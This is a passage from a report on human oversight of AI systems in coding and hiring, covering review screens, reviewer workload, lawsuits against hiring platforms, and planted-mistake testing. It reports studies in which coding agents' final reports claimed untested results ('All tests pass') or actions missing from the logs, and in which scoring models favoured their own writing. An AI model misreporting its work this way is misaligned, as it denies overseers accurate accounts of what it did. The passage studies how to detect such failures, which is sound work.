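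In the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
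| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when they recognised an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With so few participants, four of the five intervals include zero and the other only just excludes it.

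Going by the percentages, participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. The new display therefore helped people find errors faster but not find more of them, and it seems to have made them more confident when they missed one.

The researchers suspect that the display's green check marks contributed to this. A requirement got a check mark if the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, so a false claim could look like a verified result.

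Participants also wanted information that a list of actions leaves out, especially what the agent had looked for and failed to find. Some wanted to correct an assumption and have the agent continue from there. When the agent asked for approval, several wanted to propose an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting.

### Agents' reports on their own work

A developer who returns to a finished task may read only the agent's final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these reports with what the agents had done in 5,851 real coding sessions. They used the plan and final report, which the agent writes, and the log of its actions, which the surrounding software records automatically.

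On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. An AI model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match with the log.

These figures make the reports sound worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated the code that reads addresses" would count as one action even if it took ten edits. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

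Unsupported claims are a bigger problem. The researchers compared 99 claims with the logs by hand and found support for only 36. The sample included only claims that simple matching rules couldn't place, so the supported share of all claims is probably higher. One report contained the statement "All tests pass", although the agent had searched the test files but never run a test. Another described a push to the shared repository that did not appear in the log.

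Reports also tended to resemble the original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. The researchers measured this with

repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

where C is the share of the report's sequence of action types that appears in the same order in the other record. Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits but never runs the tests, and then reports all three. The plan contains the report's whole sequence and the log contains two-thirds of it, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

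The index was positive in 38.7% of sessions, and its correlation with departure from the plan was 0.55. Part of that correlation comes from how the index is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the index cannot be positive. The correlation therefore probably overstates how strongly agents drift back to their plans when they write reports.

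A reviewer can learn little from a report's completeness about whether the work needs correcting. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from reports was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

Descriptions of pull requests seem more reliable. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The automated score it used detected only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample, so the true share may be somewhat higher. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally matched their changes.

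Among 432 descriptions that Gong and colleagues judged at least partly wrong, 45% claimed changes the agent hadn't made and 22% left out significant ones. Omissions are more dangerous than false claims, because a reviewer who opens the code can easily see that a promised change is missing, but one who relies on the description has no reason to look for a change it doesn't mention. The reviewer also needs the test system's own record, because reading the code can't confirm that the tests passed.

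### What a coding approval needs

The approval screen should start with the developer's original request, because an agent that misunderstood the request will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. It should then show the exact action, including anything it would delete. Alexey Grigorev had no list of what would be deleted when he let an agent take the action that destroyed his course platform.

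The reviewer also needs to know what the action will change and whether the team can undo it. The system that will carry out the action should supply these facts where possible, for example by counting the affected rows. If the agent supplies them, the screen may repeat the agent's mistakes, as Microsoft's check marks could.

Test results are more useful if the agent didn't choose the tests. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass. In the experiment with silent defects, participants' code had passed the automatic checks. A test that the team wrote beforehand, or a comparison with the original data, gives the reviewer more independent evidence.

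Finally, the screen should list what nobody has checked, including the agent's assumptions and any part of the system that the tests don't cover.

Suppose the online shop has used its new address columns for six weeks and is ready to run the second migration, which deletes the old column. A poor approval screen might look like this:

> **Deploy to production?**
>
> The address clean-up is complete. This migration removes the old address column, which is no longer needed. All tests pass.
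>
> [Approve] [Reject]

All of this could be true, but the reviewer has nothing to check it against. "No longer needed" is an assumption, and the reviewer isn't told which tests are meant or that the deletion is permanent. The better screen below uses invented figures.

| Part of the screen | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Request | "Split customers' addresses into street, city and postcode." |
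| Exact action | Delete the column `full_address` from the live table `customers`. [Open script] |
| What will change | The table will lose the original address text for 48,210 customers. |
| Can we undo it? | Only by restoring last night's backup, which would lose today's orders. |
| Independent check | The team's script joined the new columns together and compared them with the original text: 48,020 match and 190 differ. [Open the 190] |
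| Not checked | The annual tax export, which has not run since the first migration. |
| Agent's explanation | "The old column is no longer needed." |
| Choices | Run now, postpone, send back with a comment, or reject |

The reviewer now has a reason to hesitate, because the old column may hold the only correct address for some of the 190 customers. Opening a few of those records would show whether the addresses differ only by missing commas or have cities in the postcode column. The agent's explanation comes near the end so that the reviewer sees the evidence first. Nobody has measured how many mistakes reviewers would catch with this screen, so a team would have to test it.

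The screen would take several minutes to read properly, so it is unsuitable for routine commands. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched their patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with everything in it or overwriting shared history. That is about one for every five sessions. Developers could reasonably spend a few minutes on actions that rare.

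### Explanations beside a fit score

In hiring, the evidence is the application, so reviewers should see the CV and answers beside any score. Many tools also explain their scores by highlighting words or rating the candidate on each criterion. These explanations are useful for telling rejected candidates why they were turned down, but they have not reliably helped recruiters notice mistakes.

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Participants read 16 CVs for a job as head of quality management at a car company and decided whether each applicant met a list of criteria. Half of the applicants met them. Some participants received advice, which was correct for three-quarters of the CVs.

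Human resources employees who received no advice judged 68% of the applicants correctly. Those who received advice judged 71% correctly when the advice was right and 56% when it was wrong. Whether they believed the advice came from software or a colleague made no reliable difference.

The next three experiments, with students, added explanations to the AI's advice. Two used heatmaps, which shaded the words that were supposedly important to the AI's advice. The third used a bar for each job criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise.

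| Explanation | Correct decisions without it | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bars for each criterion | 72.6% | 74.3% |

None of the explanations significantly improved decisions or helped participants reject wrong advice. Removing the time limit didn't make the heatmaps more useful. The bars made participants more confident when the advice was wrong, much as Microsoft's display seems to have done.

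This may be because checking these explanations still takes a lot of work. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five earlier studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A recruiter who sees a bar rating someone's leadership experience at 60% still has to read the CV to check it. A heatmap shows which words influenced the software, but a recruiter looking for an error also needs to know what the software overlooked.

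A more useful explanation would be a specific claim about one job criterion, with the passage that supports it. If the software reports "customer service experience: none found", a recruiter can check the candidate's previous jobs and confirm or correct this within seconds. This design is reasonable, but Cecil and colleagues also tied their bars to job criteria, and it did not help, so an employer shouldn't assume that clearer reasons will lead to more corrections.

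### Making people judge first

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they accept its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions online with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong.

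One group had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. Overall, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but participants still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

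People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more on average. *AI Watchdog* cites a later experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. An employer can't count on every recruiter benefiting from them.

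For hiring, the simplest version is to have the recruiter judge the application before seeing its score. Two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* support this order. Participants judged legal cases from testimonies, with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its assessment were more accurate than those who judged afterwards. When the AI was right, people who saw its assessment before judging were more accurate in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the larger second one.

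That comparison used the judgements people made before they saw the AI's advice. A recruiter who judges first and then sees a low score might still abandon a correct judgement. The first judgement is independent of the AI, but it may also be poor. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals without AI chose no better than chance.

Seeing the AI's answer first doesn't always lead to worse results. The Jobindex recruiters Kaya and Bogers studied saw it first and didn't become less fair, but they could also search for other candidates.

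Reviewers could answer a question about a coding agent's plan before approving it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people reviewing AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

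People who identified assumptions judged the work more accurately than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly more accurately than those who just clicked and had no question to answer. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, however, the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. The experiment therefore gives teams no good reason to add either question to plan approval.

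Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, although it did worse in the unadjusted results. In the meal experiment, people disliked the most effective designs. A company that chooses its review screen based on user preference could easily choose a less effective one.

Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait would add more than eight hours to the review of 1,000 applications, and 25 minutes a day for a developer who answers 50 prompts. Having a recruiter record a judgement first adds less time, because they need to read the application anyway. For developers, it makes sense to limit forced pauses to rare, irreversible actions.

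### When AI scores AI-written applications

Recruiters also need to know which mistakes a scoring tool makes repeatedly. For example, it may give higher scores to certain AI-written text, which matters because many applicants now use AI to write their applications.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had AI models rewrite the summaries at the top of 2,245 résumés written before AI writing tools were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one for the same person. After adjusting for writing quality, the researchers found that the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human-written one. With a gap of 82 points, a model would choose its own summary 91% of the time.

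In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted if the model scoring them had also written their summaries. Telling the model to ignore who or what had written the text reduced this bias toward its own writing, from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Combining its vote with those of two smaller models that had little of this bias reduced it further, to 30%. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and the scoring models were given only the summaries, not the rest of the résumé.

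*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test with newer models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of the models scored the letters. When the scoring models received only the letters, the most favoured writing model gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. With the CV included, the largest average gain fell to 0.12 points.

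Small differences in score can still change who gets an interview. For each job, the researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst pairing, this pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. The stronger candidates in that pairing had letters from a small model that people can run for free on their own computers, so the bias may particularly affect applicants who can't pay for a better one.

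Ordinary variation in the scores did about as much damage. Even when all the letters came from the same model, about 8% of the stronger candidates fell out of the top half. A recruiter should therefore see both a warning about writing style and how much a score varies between repeated runs.

The tool could show the recruiter one score based on the CV alone and another that includes the cover letter. If the scores differ widely, the recruiter knows that the letter made the difference and can decide whether it contains relevant information or is just well written. This would be more practical than a general warning that the tool prefers some AI-written text, which is of limited use because the recruiter usually can't tell which model an applicant used.

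### A candidate review screen

Suppose someone applies for the customer service job and the software misses five years of call-centre work on their CV. On the screen below, the recruiter judges the application first and then compares that judgement with the software's. The scores are invented.

| Step | What the recruiter sees | What the recruiter does |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The CV and answers beside the job criteria, with no score, rank or colour | Marks each criterion as met, not met or unclear, and records a provisional decision |
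| Compare | Disagreements first: "Customer service experience. You: met. Software: none found." Each finding links to the passage behind it, if there is one. | Rereads the relevant part of the CV |
| Weigh the score | CV alone: 4.1 out of 10. With cover letter: 4.3. Range over five runs: 3.8 to 4.6. Known fault: the software may miss jobs listed in a second column. | Decides whether the score adds anything |
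| Decide | Both assessments and the original application | Advances, rejects or holds the candidate, or asks for more information, and gives a reason based on the criteria |

The known fault could explain why the software found no experience, and the recruiter can confirm this in the second column. The narrow range of scores doesn't rule this out, since the software may repeat the same mistake in every run.

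The order of the applications must not reveal the scores either. In a ranked list, the 700th applicant's position reveals the low score before the recruiter opens the CV. An employer that uses scores to organise the work can mix high and low scorers in each batch.

The recruiter still spends most of the time reading. If the recruiter disagrees with the software about one in five of the 1,000 applications and spends another minute on each, the comparison adds just over three hours to the 50 hours of reading.

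## Who should review, and with what time and authority?

A reviewer should know the subject, have time to read the evidence, and be able to stop the process. Risky work also needs at least one reviewer who didn't request it. Time is the easiest of these to check, because an organisation can multiply the number of cases by the minutes each one takes and compare the result with its staff's working hours.

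### How many hours a review takes

Reading 1,000 applications takes 50 hours at three minutes each. If the recruiter compares every CV and set of answers with the job criteria and writes down a reason, five minutes each is more realistic, which brings the total to about 83 hours. An employer that allows four hours gives the recruiter about 14 seconds per application, or enough time to review only 48 of them at five minutes each.

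The same calculation applies to code. After studying code reviews at Cisco, the software company SmartBear advised developers to read no more than 500 lines an hour, or about seven seconds a line. The advice predates coding agents, but people don't read any faster now. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users.

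Suppose five developers each used to write 200 lines a day and now submit 800 with an agent. The team's output rises from 1,000 lines a day to 4,000, and the time needed to read it rises from two hours to eight. If the team still sets aside two hours, reviewers have less than two seconds a line. GitClear compared different people, and the stronger developers were more likely to use AI, so a real team's output may grow less than this. GitClear also found that AI users were only about 12% more productive than a year earlier, so much of the extra code may add more to reviewers' work than to the product.

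Osmani also cites Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Merges without review rose by 31.3%, and the median review lasted more than five times as long. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest. Faros sells software to engineering managers, and the trend may not hold everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed merges of agents' code became less common in open-source projects.

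One person probably can't read carefully for eight hours every day. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding.

### What to do when the hours don't exist

An organisation without enough reviewing time has four honest choices.

| Choice | 1,000 applications, four hours available | 4,000 lines a day, two hours available |
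|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases | Close the advert after 48 applications | Drop low-value requests until about 1,000 lines a day remain |
| More reviewers | 21 recruiters, each with four hours | Four developers, each with two hours |
| Narrower claims | State that software decided most rejections | State that people read only migrations and billing code |
| Slower output | One recruiter reads for four hours a day over 21 working days | Agents start new work only when the review queue is empty |

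Most employers would combine these. Closing the advert after 300 applications cuts the reading to 25 hours, which three recruiters could finish in just over a day. But an early closing date favours people who apply quickly, including those who use software to send their applications. Spreading the work over a month treats applicants more equally, but some of the best will have taken other jobs by then.

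A software team can slow its agents more easily than an employer can slow hiring, because most code changes can wait a few days without harming anyone. Claiming less human oversight requires no extra review hours in either setting, but an employer that does so takes on the legal duties that come with automated decisions.

### Which expertise matters

Reviewers need to know the particular job or system they are reviewing, and general experience doesn't always give them that knowledge. Amazon said that one of several incidents on its retail site in March 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Someone who reads code well could easily miss that kind of mistake, but a person who runs the affected system might know that the wiki is out of date.

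Some changes need a specialist reviewer. Osmani cites an analysis of 470 open-source pull requests by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. It found 1.5 to 2 times as many security problems in changes people wrote with AI as in changes people wrote alone. A team could therefore send any change that affects logins or payments to someone who knows security, and let whoever is free review changes to page layout.

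Recruiters usually know the hiring process better than the job. For the customer service vacancy, a call-centre supervisor might see that "collections agent" means years of difficult phone calls, which a recruiter or the software could overlook. The supervisor could explain such job titles to the recruiters before the reading starts and then judge the unclear cases, without having to read all 1,000 applications.

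The person who requested the work should normally review it, because they know best what it was for. But they are a poor choice as the only reviewer, because they may share the agent's misunderstanding. Suppose the developer who asked for the address migration assumed that every address has a postcode, and the agent wrote the script accordingly. The developer would probably find the script sensible, but a colleague who handles orders from Hong Kong, which has no postcodes, would ask what happens to those customers.

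The requester also wants the work finished and may be too confident in it. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Similarly, a hiring manager who chose fit-score weights that undervalue experience in other industries will probably undervalue it too when reading the CVs.

Independent review isn't always worth the effort. Osmani suggests considering what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. A developer working alone on a prototype with no users can reasonably rely on tests. An online shop about to change its customers' addresses should have a second person review the code.

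### Amazon's rules on second reviewers

Amazon's reported response to its outages illustrates a second-reviewer policy. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, according to a Financial Times report cited in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

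NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a different rule. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 systems that directly affect customers had to get two people to review each change and use a documentation and approval tool. The rule seems to have applied whether or not a change involved AI, which would make it compatible with Amazon's denial.

Amazon has publicly confirmed a narrower policy. After a misconfigured role interrupted a cloud service that shows customers their costs in December 2025, the company added safeguards including "mandatory peer review for production access".

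These policies apply where a mistake would do the most damage, which is a sensible use of a second person's time. However, none of the accounts includes the share of faulty changes that the extra reviewers caught. A second reviewer also can't help if engineers bypass the process. According to the internal documents, one of the March outages, which led to 6.3 million lost orders, followed a production change that skipped formal approval.

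Senior sign-off could still be useful elsewhere, because experienced engineers are more likely to know which other systems depend on a piece of code. But there are few of them. Suppose one senior engineer signs off the work of eight colleagues, who each submit five changes a day. At 15 minutes a change, that takes ten hours a day. The engineer would soon be approving changes based on who wrote them. Senior sign-off works better for a short list of changes, such as those that delete data or affect several teams.

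### When two reviewers rely on each other

Two reviewers who work independently should catch more than one. If their catch rates are *a* and *b*, and they don't tend to miss the same mistakes, their combined catch rate is

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Two people who each catch 60% of mistakes would together catch 84%. But each may read less carefully because they know the other is also checking. If this lowers each person's rate to 35%, together they would catch only 58%, slightly less than one careful reviewer, although two approvals in the log would look more reassuring than one.

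Reviewers can also share a blind spot, such as a lack of database knowledge. In the most extreme case, two reviewers who each catch 60% of mistakes always miss the same ones, so together they still catch only 60%.

An organisation can reduce this reliance by hiding each reviewer's decision until both have recorded one. It can also give them different questions to answer. For the address migration, one developer could compare the script with the approved plan while another checks whether the team can recover the data. Each then knows that nobody else is checking their part. This design is reasonable but unproven. In the visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, having two people search together did not help them find more rare targets.

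If two recruiters read every application, the time would double from 83 hours to about 167. Having a second recruiter read only the 100 applications nearest the cut-off would add just over eight hours. The second recruiter should see neither the fit score nor the first recruiter's decision.

### Practical authority

A reviewer can have the formal right to say no but be unable to use it. Practical authority means the power to refuse, a way to pause the process, and no penalty for causing a delay or disagreeing with the score.

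A reviewer's power to refuse depends on what happens after they click "reject". With a coding agent, the deployment job should stop, and the agent should not be able to reach the same result with a different command. In hiring, the recruiter should be able to move a low-scoring candidate to the next stage without asking the person who bought the software. A manager may sometimes need to overrule a reviewer, but should then record the decision under their own name.

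*A way to pause* matters because reviewers often have a doubt before they have proof. The developer checking the address migration may need a day to find out whether the tax export still uses the old column. If the only choices are "approve" and "reject", the developer has to reject the change without proof or approve it despite the doubt. A recruiter who finds three misread CVs in a row should be able to hold all the unsent rejections while someone checks the software.

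*Freedom from penalties* is harder to provide, because penalties are often side effects of ordinary targets. If a manager measures how long a recruiter takes to fill each vacancy, every pause to review makes the recruiter look slower. In an October 2026 memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Amazon's engineering leaders called counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" as measures of performance. They warned that such counts can lead to bad outcomes if they become targets, but also defended them as well correlated with useful results for now, so Amazon's teams may keep using them.

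A company can remove some of these penalties by leaving paused cases out of its speed targets and crediting reviewers for well-founded objections that turn out to be wrong. It should also name someone to settle disagreements who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

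One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane that normally flew itself. They made serious errors, and much of the blame fell on them. Elish argues that the automation's design helped put them in a situation they were poorly prepared for.

A recruiter with 14 seconds per application, who chose neither the tool nor the time limit, could take the blame in the same way.

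Amazon's statements show how easily the focus of an incident report can shift to the person involved. The company attributed the outage of its cost tool to "user error" and used similar words about the AI-related incident in March. But in March it also accepted that its systems had allowed the mistake to have too broad an impact, and it changed its internal guidance, so it didn't treat the engineer as the whole problem.

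Reviewers are sometimes at fault. A developer who had an hour to review a readable script and the power to reject it, but approved it without reading it, bears real responsibility for the result. The organisation can assign responsibility more fairly if it records in advance who chose the tool, who set the reviewers' hours and who can switch the tool off.

### Mobley v. Workday

Two US lawsuits are testing how responsible a hiring platform is for what happens to applicants. Derek Mobley filed the older one, against Workday, in 2023. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who reports having anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

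Workday doesn't employ the people who apply through its software, so the plaintiffs needed a reason to hold it responsible. The court accepted at an early stage that Workday could be the employers' "agent". According to the law firm Akin, the judge found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. This let the case continue but did not establish that any employer had done so.

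In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday. In June 2026, it let claims under California's discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The following month, the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*).

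On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject the plaintiffs' request to sue as nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, and that a court could therefore only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective.

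This defence makes recruiters' working conditions important evidence. If an employer's records show that recruiters opened low-ranked applications and often advanced them, Workday has a good argument that people made the decisions. The plaintiffs can argue that the software made them if recruiters had only seconds for each application. Conditions probably differ among hundreds of employers, which supports Workday's objection to one large case even if some employers delegated their decisions to the software.

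Workday also points out that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features did no harm, because most applicants for most jobs get rejected or hear nothing anyway. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated, and a finding that Workday acted as an agent would not automatically release the employers that used it from liability.

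### The Eightfold case

Erin Kistler and other applicants sued the recruitment platform Eightfold AI in 2026 on a different basis. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that gives people rights over reports that others compile about them, including reports for employers. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they allege that Eightfold compiled their personal data without the required disclosures or consent. Eightfold's software assesses applicants' fit and labels people "team player" or "introvert" before a person reads their applications.

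The plaintiffs need to show that Eightfold produced "consumer reports" without following the required procedures. They don't have to prove that the software is biased, as National Law Review notes. The law provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of one million people could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. Kistler told the New York Times, "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues."

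Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates chose to share or its customers provided. In April, it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). At the start of October, Mills (2026) still described the case in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* as a test of whether the law covers AI scoring tools.

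Human review matters less here than in the Workday case. A recruiter who reads every application carefully might correct a misleading label, but applicants would still lack a disclosure that the platform should have made. If the plaintiffs win, platforms may have their own duties to applicants, however much time and authority employers give recruiters.

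## How can an organisation tell whether its checkpoint works?

The most direct test is to plant known mistakes among real cases and count how many the reviewers stop. Approval and override rates don't measure this.

### Two reviewers who both approve 99%

Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 proposals and 10 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and approves the other 990, an approval rate of 99%. A careless reviewer who rejects 10 good proposals at random and approves everything else, including all 10 mistakes, has the same approval rate.

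Three other measures separate them. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. The false-rejection rate is the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects. The harm that got through is the total harm from the mistakes the reviewer approved, which the table measures in repair time at five hours per mistake.

| Measure | Perfect reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
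| Approval rate | 990 ÷ 1,000 = 99% | 990 ÷ 1,000 = 99% |
| Catch rate | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% | 0 ÷ 10 = 0% |
| False-rejection rate | 0 ÷ 990 = 0% | 10 ÷ 990 = 1% |
| Harm that got through | 0 hours | 10 × 5 = 50 hours |

An organisation needs to measure harm separately from the catch rate because some mistakes do more harm than others. If nine mistakes would each waste an hour and a tenth would waste 40, a reviewer who misses only the tenth has a catch rate of 90% but lets through 40 of the 49 hours of harm.

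Agreement rates have the same weakness. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This could mean that the tool is good or that officers defer to it, and nobody can tell which without knowing how often it was wrong.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposed framework for AI in software security, therefore compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It treats a person who never overrides a fallible machine as not reviewing. This conclusion is fair only once the person has handled enough cases. If 1% of proposals are wrong, a batch of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no mistakes, while a batch of 500 has less than a 1% chance.

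A reviewer can also reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, so the organisation needs to report the false-rejection rate too. Combining the two rates into one score can mislead. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) used instructions to change how readily 31 airport security officers reported a threat. One such score, sensitivity (d′), should reflect only the officers' ability to tell threats from harmless items, but it fell when they reported threats more readily.

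### Planting mistakes step by step

The organisation first chooses realistic mistakes, ideally from its own past incidents. This is harder than it sounds. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in psychology papers, but the first set was too easy for the models to find. Creating harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In a database migration, omitting a step that copies some of the addresses may be a better test than adding an obvious deletion.

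It then inserts the mistakes at a low rate, so that reviewers don't start expecting one in every batch. It should insert some of them before any automated filter runs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted mistakes that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It estimates that Anthropic's staff review about 50 agent runs a week, less than 0.01% of agent activity. Planting mistakes only in those 50 runs would not show whether the monitors fail to pass on dangerous work.

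The planted mistakes must not be able to take effect. Anthropic ensured this with its 1,053 testers by changing only the text of a prompt. For code changes, the deployment system can keep a list of planted changes and refuse to run them even if someone approves them.

The organisation records each decision and the evidence the reviewer opened, which few users of coding agents do now. It then tells the reviewer which mistake was planted, whether they caught it, and what would have revealed it. It should also keep unused mistakes secret and replace them regularly, because reviewers who recognise them can pass the test without reviewing properly.

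An organisation needs to repeat the test when the software changes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people checking matches made by face-recognition software. At the strictest setting, the software made fewer false matches, but people caught the remaining ones at less than half the rate they did at looser settings. An improved coding agent could likewise make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could be harder to spot.

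### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for years. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. After responding, the security officer immediately learns whether they caught it. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before screening again, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

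Planted targets can also improve detection of real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 81 students, adding planted targets raised detection of real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. Another experiment used two kinds of target but planted only one, and detection of the other kind did not improve. A team that plants only faulty deletions may make reviewers better at spotting those but not leaked passwords.

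A quarter of the searches in those blocks were planted. An organisation could still measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting one mistake per 100 code changes, but the experiments don't show that so few would keep reviewers alert. Evidence from airports is encouraging but less controlled. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used planted threats had higher detection rates than airports that didn't, and officers found the work more engaging.

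Planted threats can be too easy to spot. In the 2022 study, officers judged 34% of 600 planted images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. The average hit rate at that airport was 88%, which probably overstates the share of real threats its officers would find. Officers who did well on planted images also did better in a certification test, so the hit rate is more useful for comparing officers than as an absolute figure.

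The distortion may be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, a follow-up with 83 officers, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that threats lying at an odd angle to the other items were easier to spot. They estimated that without this flaw the miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%, but the estimate doesn't account for implausible hiding places.

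### How many planted mistakes are enough?

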